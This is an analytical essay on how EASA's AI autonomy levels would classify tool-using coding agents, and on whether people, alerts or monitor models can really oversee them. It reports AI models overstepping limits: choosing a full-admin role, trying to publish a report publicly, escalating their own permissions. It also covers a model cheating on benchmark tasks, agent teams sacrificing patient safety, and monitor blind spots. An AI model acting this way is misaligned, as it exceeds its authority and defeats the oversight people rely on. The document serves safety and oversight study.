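NPA 2025-07, the first set of proposed rules, consists of detailed specifications, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Issue 02 had anticipated a different legal form, a general "Part-AI" that would apply across the aviation domains.

How much of Chapter D the proposal keeps is less certain. In its summary of the proposal, EASA mentions neither the two criteria nor the ceilings, though it expects the material to maintain the current level of safety. Halldale describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent and names transparency, human oversight and lifecycle safety among the challenges they address. That description would be compatible with either keeping or changing the old ceilings.

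### What the 2026 draft adds

EASA predicted in Issue 02 that work on Level 3 would increase the number of objectives. In its preview of the human-factors guidance, it expected a "very high" change in how people and machines interact at Level 3A, which would require guidance beyond that for Level 2. At Level 3B, it expected no human-factors guidance for operations, because there would be no end user. Simply extending the existing pattern would therefore not work, because if the AI level changed only the human-factors duties, the most autonomous systems would have the fewest duties.

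According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 provides for remote and delegated oversight, and delegated oversight turns a human-factors duty into a technical one because developers have to build the overseer. The essay also describes the draft's safety risk mitigation block as a way to manage automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. In Issue 02, that block mainly dealt with models that nobody could fully explain.

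The same essay describes a new idea in the draft called "net safety benefit", under which an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails, and has given no credit for accidents the system might prevent. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set minimum. A dedicated EASA governance board would judge each case.

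If the essay is right, this would relax Issue 02's rule against reducing assurance levels inside machine-learning components. The practical effect could be large, because a reduction from DAL B to DAL C would move a component from above the old ceiling to just within it. The essay does not say whether the draft keeps that ceiling, or whether EASA would apply it before or after the reduction, so it is unclear whether the component would then be eligible.

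The argument for the idea is that caution can cause harm. If a warning system would prevent more accidents than it caused, keeping it out of the cockpit until its developer had met every objective at the higher level would expose people to accidents it could have prevented.

The word "demonstrably" creates a difficulty. To show a net benefit, the developer needs reliable figures for how often the system helps and how often it does harm, and some of the best evidence for them comes from the assurance work that the reduction would scale back. On the reading above, for example, a component that dropped from DAL C to DAL D would no longer need generalisation bounds, even though the claimed benefit depends on the model performing in service as it did in testing.

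Data from real operations could partly fill the gap. The essay reports that the draft would let systems run in "shadow operations" to gather such data, presumably with nobody acting on their outputs. Engineers could then compare what the system would have done with what the crew did. This would work well for a system that detects hazards, because engineers can check afterwards whether each hazard was real. They would learn much less about a Level 2B assistant, because its benefit depends on how pilots respond to it, and in shadow operation pilots would have nothing to respond to.

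## At which level would a tool-using agent sit?

EASA has not classified any general-purpose agent. Anyone who knows how an agent is configured can still apply EASA's test by identifying the end user and the high-level task, then asking who decides, who acts and how much authority the person keeps. The levels below come from applying Issue 02 to five invented deployments of one model. They are an interpretation that EASA might not share, and the Level 3 results are the least certain because Issue 02 only outlines that level.

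### Five deployments of one model

Suppose a company that runs an online shop uses the same language model in five ways.

| Deployment | End user | High-level task | Who decides | Who acts | End user's authority | AI level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Chat assistant without tools | Programmer | Find out why the checkout fails | Programmer, with advice | Programmer | Full | 1B (1A if it can only explain) |
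| (b) Agent that asks before every command | Programmer | Fix the checkout | Programmer, one command at a time | Agent | Full | 2A (1B is arguable) |
| (c) Agent that runs commands while the programmer watches | Programmer | Fix the checkout | Agent, unless the programmer interrupts | Agent | Partial | 2B (2A is arguable) |
| (d) Agent that works overnight and sends alerts | Engineer on call | Work through a list of bugs | Agent | Agent | Limited, after an alert | 3A |
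| (e) Team of agents started by another program | None | Keep the shop's software libraries up to date | Agents | Agents | None | 3B |

In deployment (a), the programmer pastes code into a chat window. An assistant that only explains the code supports analysis, which is Level 1A, while one that recommends a fix supports a decision, which is Level 1B. The programmer can ask a general chat assistant for a recommendation, so its full capability puts it at 1B. To keep it at 1A, the company would have to restrict it, for example to summarising error logs. The model chooses the words of its answer without approval, but that does not raise the level. EASA warns applicants not to classify such small internal functions separately, and the answer changes nothing in the shop until the programmer acts on it.

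In deployment (b), the programmer approves each command and the agent runs it. EASA's statements conflict on this combination. Its radio example favours 1B, while its sentence about a "course of actions" favours 2A. A terminal command can be as small as the radio entry, such as renaming a file, or it can start a script that rewrites a thousand files and restarts the server. The programmer approves either one with the same keypress. Since the level has to cover the most the system can do, 2A is the better answer. The rule to assume the higher level in case of doubt also gives 2A.

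The coding agent in deployment (c) matches the dynamic allocation pattern of Level 2B. It may choose hundreds of commands as it goes, and the programmer can redivide the work halfway through by typing "leave the database to me". The agent also acts without waiting for approval, so it holds some authority, which points to 2B as well. But the division of work is a better way to separate the levels, because EASA's automatic landing system also acts without waiting and EASA puts it at 2A. That system makes a few decisions that its designers laid down in advance. An agent that only ran the tests and corrected the formatting, always in the same order, would also fit 2A.

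Level 2B is still an awkward fit, because EASA also expects a 2B system to maintain a shared understanding of the situation with its user. A coding agent can act with the authority of a 2B system without keeping the programmer informed. Level 2 also requires that the user be able to intervene in every action, which is arguably impossible if the agent issues commands faster than anyone can read them. Such an agent would belong at 3A even with the programmer sitting in front of the screen.

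Deployment (d) resembles EASA's example of a drone fleet whose operator steps in after an alert. The engineer on call sleeps while the agent works, and the scaffold messages them if, say, the same test keeps failing. EASA allows the end user of a 3A system to return to partial or full authority, depending on the concept of operations and events. The level therefore stays the same if the engineer gets up and approves the remaining commands one by one.

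One could argue for a much lower level, Level 1B, if the agent works on a separate copy of the code and the engineer reviews the result in the morning. If the high-level task is "change the shop's software", a person still makes the decision. The commands the agent ran overnight count as internal steps, and its result is only a suggestion. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses agents in roughly this way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Nuro's overnight research agents return finished pull requests (proposed changes to the code) for review by morning.

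This argument works only if rejecting the proposed change undoes everything the agent did. An agent with network access could have sent customer data elsewhere, spent money or altered a shared database overnight, and the engineer cannot reverse all of that by rejecting the change. Unless the company can exclude such effects, the level is in doubt and 3A is the safer classification.

In deployment (e), a scheduling program starts several agents every night. They update the shop's software libraries and publish a new version if the tests pass. One agent may coordinate and check the others, but it isn't an end user, because an end user is a person. The shop's customers aren't end users of the agents either, since they deal with the shop and have no part in the updates. The system therefore has no end user, which puts it at level 3B.

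A system that runs without people does not necessarily belong at the top of the scale. A nightly program that only labelled old log files for storage could qualify for the new Level 0. The agents in deployment (e) cannot qualify for that level because they decide what to install and then install it.

### What current coding agents allow

All five deployments have close counterparts in products on sale, often within a single product. Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes that set what the agent may do without asking. The last two columns below apply EASA's test to these modes.

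| Mode | What runs without asking | Level if a programmer watches | If nobody watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | 2A | Agent waits for approval |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, common file commands | 2B | Agent waits when it needs any other command |
| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that an automatic check approves | 1B until the user approves the plan | Agent waits with its plan |
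| Auto | Everything, subject to automatic checks | 2B | 3A if someone can respond to an alert |
| Don't ask | Only tools approved in advance | 2A or 2B | 3B |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | 2B | 3B |

The level depends on both the mode and whether someone is there to watch the session. A session in auto mode is at level 2B while the programmer who started it watches, and at 3A if the programmer goes home and leaves it running.

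In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run. It blocks those that go beyond the request, target systems it doesn't recognise, or appear to result from hostile text the agent has read. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. This fallback works much like the alert in EASA's Level 3A.

Approval by a classifier does not preserve the user's authority in EASA's sense, because EASA's scheme pairs the AI with a human. Switching from manual to auto mode therefore raises the AI level, even though the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in Anthropic's own tests. The level depends on who holds authority, so a change that raises it can still reduce risk. The closest match to classifier approval in EASA's scheme is the "delegated oversight" that *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*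 describes in the 2026 draft.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls on Codex, its coding agent. The sandbox mode limits what Codex can reach, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. For projects under version control, OpenAI recommends a setting that lets Codex edit files and run commands on its own inside the project folder but requires it to ask before going outside the folder or using the network. The least restrictive setting, which OpenAI calls full access, has no sandbox and no approval prompts. Users can also have a reviewer agent answer approval requests for them.

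The two controls correspond fairly well to two of EASA's concepts. The sandbox limits the tasks the agent can take on, as an allocation scheme does, while the approval policy affects who has authority over those tasks. Because the two are separate, an agent that never asks for approval is not necessarily at Level 3. For example, Codex can run with a read-only sandbox and with approval prompts switched off. It can then only read files and answer questions, so a programmer who uses its answers has a Level 1 system.

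### One product, one level

Anthropic documents a way to run Claude Code unattended in a container, an isolated environment on a computer, with nearly all permission checks off. Because a product is classified by its highest level, Claude Code is at 3B. A bank whose programmers approve every command is still using a 3B system, but cautiously.

A classification based on manual mode would miss a large share of what people do with Claude Code. Users in a terminal can easily switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, and the prompt that asks them to approve a command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode. People also commonly use the more autonomous modes. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, although Enterprise customers still start in manual mode. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions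 start with permission checks bypassed.

The drawback is that the rule puts products with very different typical uses in the same class. If every major coding agent is at 3B because someone could run it unattended, the bank's regulator can't tell from the level how the bank uses its agent, which is what the regulator would want to know.

The bank could answer by defining the system more narrowly. An administrator can remove auto mode for a whole organisation, and on business plans the organisation's policy controls whether the desktop app offers bypass mode. If the bank blocks every unattended mode in a way its programmers cannot undo, the system is no longer capable of Level 3, and one could fairly classify it at Level 2. Only the system around the network differs, as with Daedalean's landing guidance and the autopilot. A setting that programmers could reverse would not be enough, because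 full capability includes whatever the user can switch on.

### Goals in a sentence and plans made on the way

The test needs a high-level task, which examples (b) to (e) supplied. A real coding agent has no fixed task when its developer releases it. The programmer types "make the checkout faster", and the agent works out the tasks. EASA describes a goal as a "predefined higher-level purpose" and tasks as discrete and complete activities, which the applicant documents before classifying the system. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for.

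The developer could document the broadest possible task, such as "carry out the software work that the user describes". The level would still make sense, because it depends on who approves what, but the concept of operations would lose most of its content. EASA wants it to set out scenarios, each with a triggering event and a sequence of actions in response, including cases where the system performs badly. With a general agent, almost every instruction creates a new scenario.

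A one-sentence goal also doesn't specify which means the user has authorised. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it selected a role with full administrative control of the account. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked both actions. In both cases the user had approved the goal but would probably have refused the means Claude chose. Choosing the means without approval is authority in EASA's sense, so a short instruction can give an agent a good deal of authority.

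The user can take back some of that authority by having the agent plan first. In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the code until the user approves. If the plan specifies each step and the agent keeps to it, the user has made the decisions and the machine carries them out, which is Level 2A. A step such as "improve the slow database queries" leaves most of the decisions to the agent. The level also depends on the mode used after approval. When approving the plan, the user chooses whether to continue in auto mode or review each edit by hand, and these choices lead to different levels for the same plan.

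Boeing's auto-taxi system also makes a plan that its users approve. But its routes follow existing taxiways, and it can't add a completely different kind of step. When a coding agent's first fix fails, the agent may abandon the approved approach and try something its user has never considered.

### Sub-agents

Many agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them parts of a job. EASA classifies the whole AI-based system, so a parent agent and its sub-agents count as one system with one level. A developer therefore can't claim a lower level by presenting each agent as a separate system.

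It also means that delegation can raise the level. In deployment (c), a programmer may be able to follow the one agent at work. If that agent starts ten sub-agents that run commands at the same time, the programmer can hardly cross-check every decision, and the session moves towards 3A even though nobody has changed a setting. In Anthropic's software for building agents, sub-agents inherit the parent's mode if it is accept edits, auto or bypass, so the permission a user gives one agent also covers sub-agents it starts later.

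An agent could raise its own level by launching another agent with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has taken steps to prevent this in Claude Code. Asking Claude in the chat to change the permission mode has no effect. In auto mode, the classifier by default blocks the launch of agent loops that run without human approval or a sandbox. It also blocks keystrokes sent to Claude Code's own terminal window, which it treats as an attempt by the agent to change its own permissions, and it checks messages between agents before delivery. These measures leave the choice of level to people, provided the classifier recognises each attempt to get around them. Bypass mode does not use the classifier, though a few safeguards on messages between sessions remain.

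### Tools that an agent makes for itself

Level 2 assumes that the allocation scheme is fixed. This assumption fits agents less well than any other in EASA's classification, because an agent with a command line can write a new program, install someone else's, or save a script and instructions as a reusable "skill" for later sessions.

Whether a new tool widens the scheme depends on how the scheme is defined. If it is everything the sandbox allows, a script that the agent writes inside the sandbox adds nothing, since the agent could have typed the same commands one at a time. If it is the list of tasks the designers had in mind, almost every useful script adds something. The sandbox definition is more workable because an engineer can check a boundary that the operating system enforces, but can't check what the designers had in mind.

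On that reading, the scheme stays fixed only as long as the agent cannot change the boundary. In the default sandbox for editing a project, OpenAI makes the folders that hold Codex's configuration read-only, along with everything inside them. Requesting extra permissions or running a skill's script can also trigger an approval prompt. An agent that works within these limits could plausibly meet the fixed-scheme condition, however many scripts it writes.

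With full access, there is no such boundary, and the agent can do any task that the computer, its network connection and any stored passwords make possible. If the agent finds the key to a cloud account in a file, it can then rent servers or delete backups, though neither the developer nor the programmer put those tasks in a scheme. The system that EASA classifies has then changed, even if the model's weights stay frozen as Issue 02 requires.

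Such a system does not meet the definition of Level 2, and it may not fit Level 3 either. Suppose the agent asks before it installs each new tool and before it runs each command. The programmer has full authority, which excludes Level 3, but the scheme keeps growing, which excludes Level 2. The rule about doubt would give 3A, but that label would wrongly suggest that the person steps in only after an alert. It would be more faithful to EASA's approach to treat each new tool as a design change that requires a new classification. However, a coding agent may make several such changes in an hour, while in aviation they come one at a time, with paperwork.

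### Does the length of a run matter?

EASA's levels do not depend on how long a system runs. An automatic system that a pilot monitors for hours remains at Level 2, while a program that makes one unsupervised decision in a second could be at Level 3B. Duration matters only indirectly. Nobody can watch a screen attentively for ten hours, so an agent on a long run tends to end up unmonitored. A long run also leaves more time for decisions to build on each other.

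The best-known measure linking AI agents with time comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent built on that model would succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%.

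METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. It then places the model in a scaffold and runs it on each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human working time. If *t* is that time, *h* the 50% horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, one can write the curve as

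p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. An illustrative model with *h* = 16 hours and *β* = 1 has an 80% chance of success on four-hour tasks, and reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not report horizons at 99%, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

Time horizons have grown quickly. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, lists two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours.

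METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure such models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. Estimates for recent models also depend more on the method of analysis. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one error in the statistical model lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

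The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is even less certain, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it leaves those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans 16 hours. METR explicitly rejects reading it as permission, or even an ability, to work alone for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task might take an agent an afternoon. A much weaker agent could run all night and accomplish nothing. METR would also count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

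The horizon also doesn't measure authority. METR lets every agent it tests work through a task without help, so a model with a horizon of two minutes has as much freedom in the test as one with a horizon of 16 hours. The two differ in how often they succeed. The online shop, by contrast, uses the same model throughout, and its deployments range from 1B to 3B because the company gives the model different tools and permissions. If the company put a far less capable model in charge of restarting a server at night, with nobody watching, that system would also be at 3B.

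A longer horizon gives companies a reason to grant more authority. Approving every command is a nuisance even in a ten-minute job, and doing it for eight hours defeats the purpose of handing the job over. Anthropic, for example, promotes auto mode as a way to leave models built for long-running work unattended for hours. But the horizon is usually defined as the task length at which an agent fails half the time. A company that used it to set the length of overnight jobs should expect about half of the longest ones to be unfinished or wrong in the morning.

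## Can a person supervising an agent really intervene?

A system belongs at Level 2 only if its end user can intervene in every decision or action. A permission setting can give a programmer a key that stops the agent, but the key helps only if the programmer notices a problem in time. That depends on how fast the agent works and how quickly a person can understand what it is doing. Whether an agent belongs at Level 2 or Level 3 therefore depends partly on the abilities of the person supervising it, and can't be determined from its settings alone.

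EASA similarly warns in its conference paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the role a system gives its user is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

### Six hundred actions in three hours

Suppose a coding agent takes 600 actions in three hours, or one every 18 seconds, and its user needs 30 seconds to read and judge each one. Checking them all would take five hours. The user would finish checking the hundredth action 20 minutes after the agent carried it out, and 240 actions would still be unchecked when the agent completed the job.

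The user could make the agent wait for approval before each action. Each one would then take 48 seconds, and the three-hour job would take eight hours, with the user at the screen throughout. Many users would start approving commands without reading them, or switch the prompts off.

Suppose the company classified this agent as Level 2A because it follows a fixed procedure and somebody watches it. At 2A the user should be able to cross-check every decision. This user can check only three in five, and in practice will step in when an error message appears or something looks odd. An operator at Level 3A works in much the same way, so the system is used as 3A despite its 2A classification. It may also lack the purpose-built, tested alert that a system designed for 3A would have.

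The calculation assumes that every action needs a full check, and many don't. If a share *s* of the actions needs checking, each check takes *c* seconds and the agent acts every *g* seconds, the user can keep up as long as

s × c ≤ g

With the figures above, *s* can be at most 60%. That still leaves the user no time for anything else, and few people can concentrate fully for three hours.

Whether an action is reversible may matter more than how long it takes to check. A programmer can undo a bad edit an hour later, but can't unsend an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models as agents, found that only 0.8% of nearly a million randomly sampled tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a run of 600 actions would contain about five irreversible ones, which a person could check in two and a half minutes.

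It is hard to find the five before the agent carries them out. If software picks them out, its accuracy limits the user's ability to intervene. The 0.8% is an average over very different agents, and a Claude model estimated it from the limited context around each call.

### Complacency

A person who can keep up with an agent may still stop paying attention. Parasuraman, whose four functions EASA borrowed, and Manzey reviewed the older research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They separate complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little, from automation bias, in which people follow its advice despite contradictory evidence. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation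 bias.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the law of human oversight, describes a more recent randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance. This share does not show that they did worse with the AI than without it. They were also judging diagnoses, while an agent's user has to follow a series of actions that build on one another.

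*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies Sheridan's theory of supervisory control to agents. In that theory, a person moves from operating a process to supervising the machine that operates it. The paper points out that the more automated the process is, the less a supervisor can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automating it. For example, a company that bought an agent to save its programmers' time will not want them to spend that time watching it.

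### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people supervise a coding agent. It analysed interactive Claude Code sessions by users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. At the time, the product asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

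More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it stops for any reason.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users watch the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. On this view, the 600-action example measures the wrong thing, because a good supervisor doesn't read every command. A programmer who knows the project can see at a glance that the agent is rewriting the wrong module. This kind of monitoring is close to what EASA means by supervision at Level 2B.

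Most turns are also much shorter than three hours. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Long turns have probably become more common since auto mode became the default on several plans.

The reply is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. The rate shows that experienced users are watching at least some of the time, but not how many mistakes they miss, because nobody knows how many uninterrupted turns called for an interruption. Many interruptions also had little to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.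 Anthropic adds that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. A better test would plant harmful actions in ordinary sessions and count how many the users stopped in time.

The study's data on other companies' agents are less encouraging. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

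Agents can reduce the supervisor's load by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A supervisor may have more influence on a job by answering ten good questions than by skimming 600 commands. But this works only if the agent recognises when it is unsure, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

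There is little other research on people who review agents' work. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, who found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code an agent has written. These developers may be better at instructing the agent, or they may be reading its code less carefully. Acceptance rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners, nearly all of whom described a human in the loop as today's default. Many expected a move to a human "on the loop", who oversees the system without controlling it directly. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to withdraw the human gradually as confidence in the system grew. Confidence is a poor guide unless someone also measures how often the system fails, because people who trust a machine tend to check it less.

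### What Article 14 requires

European law also requires more than a formal right to intervene. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as the systems are in use.

According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, read its output correctly, set that output aside, and shut the system down. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

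The user in the 600-action example can stop the agent at any moment but does not have time to read its output, let alone interpret it. If the Act covered that agent, the user's oversight would probably not count as effective. The European Commission takes a similar position in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. Under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The passage concerns classification rather than Article 14, but its test is also what the person can actually do. The same reasoning supports treating the nominal 2A system as 3A.

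Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and a coding agent used by an ordinary online shop would not normally be one. In aviation, the article applies indirectly, through EASA's rules.

### Oversight by alert

At Level 3, nobody follows the system closely enough to meet the Level 2 condition. EASA's 2026 draft offers two substitutes, which *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes as remote and delegated oversight.

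A remote supervisor needs time to respond to an alert. Suppose the engineer on call in deployment (d), the overnight agent, needs ten minutes to wake up, log in and understand what has happened. If the agent kept working at one action every 18 seconds, it would take another 33 actions in that time. Remote oversight should be easier for most software work than for flying, because a coding agent can usually pause and wait with almost no harm, while an aircraft in flight cannot. The exception is when the agent is running something live, such as a payment service under attack.

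Making sure the alert goes off is harder. If the scaffold messages the engineer when the same test keeps failing, an agent that deletes the test won't trigger a message. The designers have to foresee which kinds of failure need an alert, because nothing will wake the engineer for the ones they miss.

Remote oversight is fairly easy to reconcile with Article 14, because a person is still responsible for overseeing the system while it runs. Its effectiveness depends on the alerts and on the engineer's ability to take over.

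### Oversight by another machine

Delegated oversight replaces the human watcher with an independent system that emulates one. Its defenders could argue that people still oversee the operation through this system, because they design it, set its limits and can shut everything down. Article 14 also mentions interface tools as a means of oversight.

The Act requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system while it is in use, but at Level 3B no end user is there to disregard an output. EASA may have more leeway than a company directly subject to the Act, because the aviation rules only have to take its requirements into account.

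In current agents, the closest thing to delegated oversight is one AI model monitoring another, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does. Such a monitor largely solves the problem of time, because it can check a command in seconds and works equally well after eight hours. How much protection it adds depends on whether its failures are independent of the agent's.

Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent proposes is harmful, and its monitor misses 5% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, one action in 20,000 is both harmful and undetected. With 600 actions per run, that is about one every 33 runs. Now suppose half of the harmful actions come from a blind spot the two models share. The monitor misses all of those and 5% of the rest, or 52.5% in total, so a harmful action gets through about once every three runs.

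A second copy of the model with a different instruction is not independent in this sense, because it has learned the same mistakes. A model with different training data, preferably from another developer, would be less likely to share them, though models from different developers may still have similar blind spots if they were trained on similar text.

The monitor should also see the agent's actual commands and their effects, not only the agent's account of them, which could be misleading. The agent should have no way to change the monitor's settings or send it messages. Otherwise, hostile text on a web page could take over both models at once.

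Engineers have to measure how often the monitor misses the mistakes this particular agent makes. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful commands in a general collection might catch far fewer of this agent's mistakes.

Some checks, such as a sandbox that blocks network access, need no second model and work regardless of why the agent made a mistake. But a sandbox enforces only the rules that people thought of in advance, and the purpose of emulating a human is to catch the problems they did not foresee.

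### Agents that check one another

Monitoring becomes harder when several agents work together. If nine agents each act every 18 seconds, together they produce an action every two seconds on average, which is too fast for a person to follow. Ideally, the agents would catch each other's mistakes.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The comparison covered five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and set-up.

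In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety requirement. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the lowest possible average was $1,445.

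Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to weigh limiting misinformation against gaining page views, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from how the same team does on another task.

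Srinivasan and colleagues explain much of the sepsis gap by diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Taking those three behaviours into account reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fits the news task less well. In that task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

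Within the teams, the experimenters tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements consistently brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

It worked better to make one of the eight coders a safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with a safety lead scored 26 points higher than ordinary teams. In the most reliable arrangement, which raised the score by 32 points, the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the news task, this combination brought teams within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

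The safety lead ran on the same model as the reviewers who had failed, so its success must have come from its responsibility and authority rather than from different training. This complicates the case for independence, because an independent overseer that is responsible only for its own small check may repeat the reviewers' failure. But a lead that rewrites the program is no longer independent of it, and the aviation practice of checking "with independence" would require someone else to check the lead's changes. An oversight system for Level 3 would probably need to be responsible for the whole operation and have the power to stop it, without doing any of the work itself.

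The study did not include teams that mixed different models, so it cannot show whether reviewers from another developer would have done better. It also measured how the agents compromised between two conflicting goals, and a team that only has to avoid a forbidden action might behave differently.

### How much control should people keep?

The European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, would avoid most of these problems by keeping decisions with people. In their December 2025 joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, they argue that an AI system should present options to a pilot and never a fixed outcome. They say the pilot should choose which option to take, if any, start any action, and be able to override any automation that receives input from an AI system.

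This position allows EASA's Level 1 and perhaps the part of Level 2A in which the machine carries out the pilot's decisions. It rules out automatic landing, which is EASA's example of Level 2A. ECA and IFALPA also consider "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can trace how they reach a decision. This could exclude many neural networks, even at Level 1A.

ECA and IFALPA's best argument is that as long as pilots are accountable for the outcome of a decision, they need a matching degree of control over it. The two groups also warn that sharing decisions with a machine would blur who is liable, and could tempt people to choose actions that shift the blame over the safest ones. A programmer who approves 600 commands without time to read them is in the position these groups object to, responsible for decisions that somebody else effectively made.

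Aviation professionals as a whole seem less certain. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey that closed in January 2024 and covered 231 people with some connection to AI. They rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for eight hypothetical uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint. Acceptance averaged 4.27 for a system that would take over and start a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. A scenario about teaming with an AI-based system scored 4.71, the second-highest result. Still, 171 of the 231 rejected at least one of the eight uses.

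The lowest score, 3.62 for comfort, went to a scenario in which AI takes over an air traffic controller's role and the controller loses skills. Respondents doubted that they could recover the situation manually if the technology failed. This is a serious problem for remote oversight, which relies on a person who rarely does the work to take over when the technology fails.

The survey is a rough guide to industry opinion. Respondents chose to take part, 76% of them worked directly with AI-based systems, and they judged hypothetical cases.

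Anthropic argues that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer regulators to ask whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer restrictions, but it has a good argument here, since a person who has to approve actions every few seconds soon stops judging them. The auto mode classifier also outperformed human reviewers in Anthropic's tests, which supports less human involvement.

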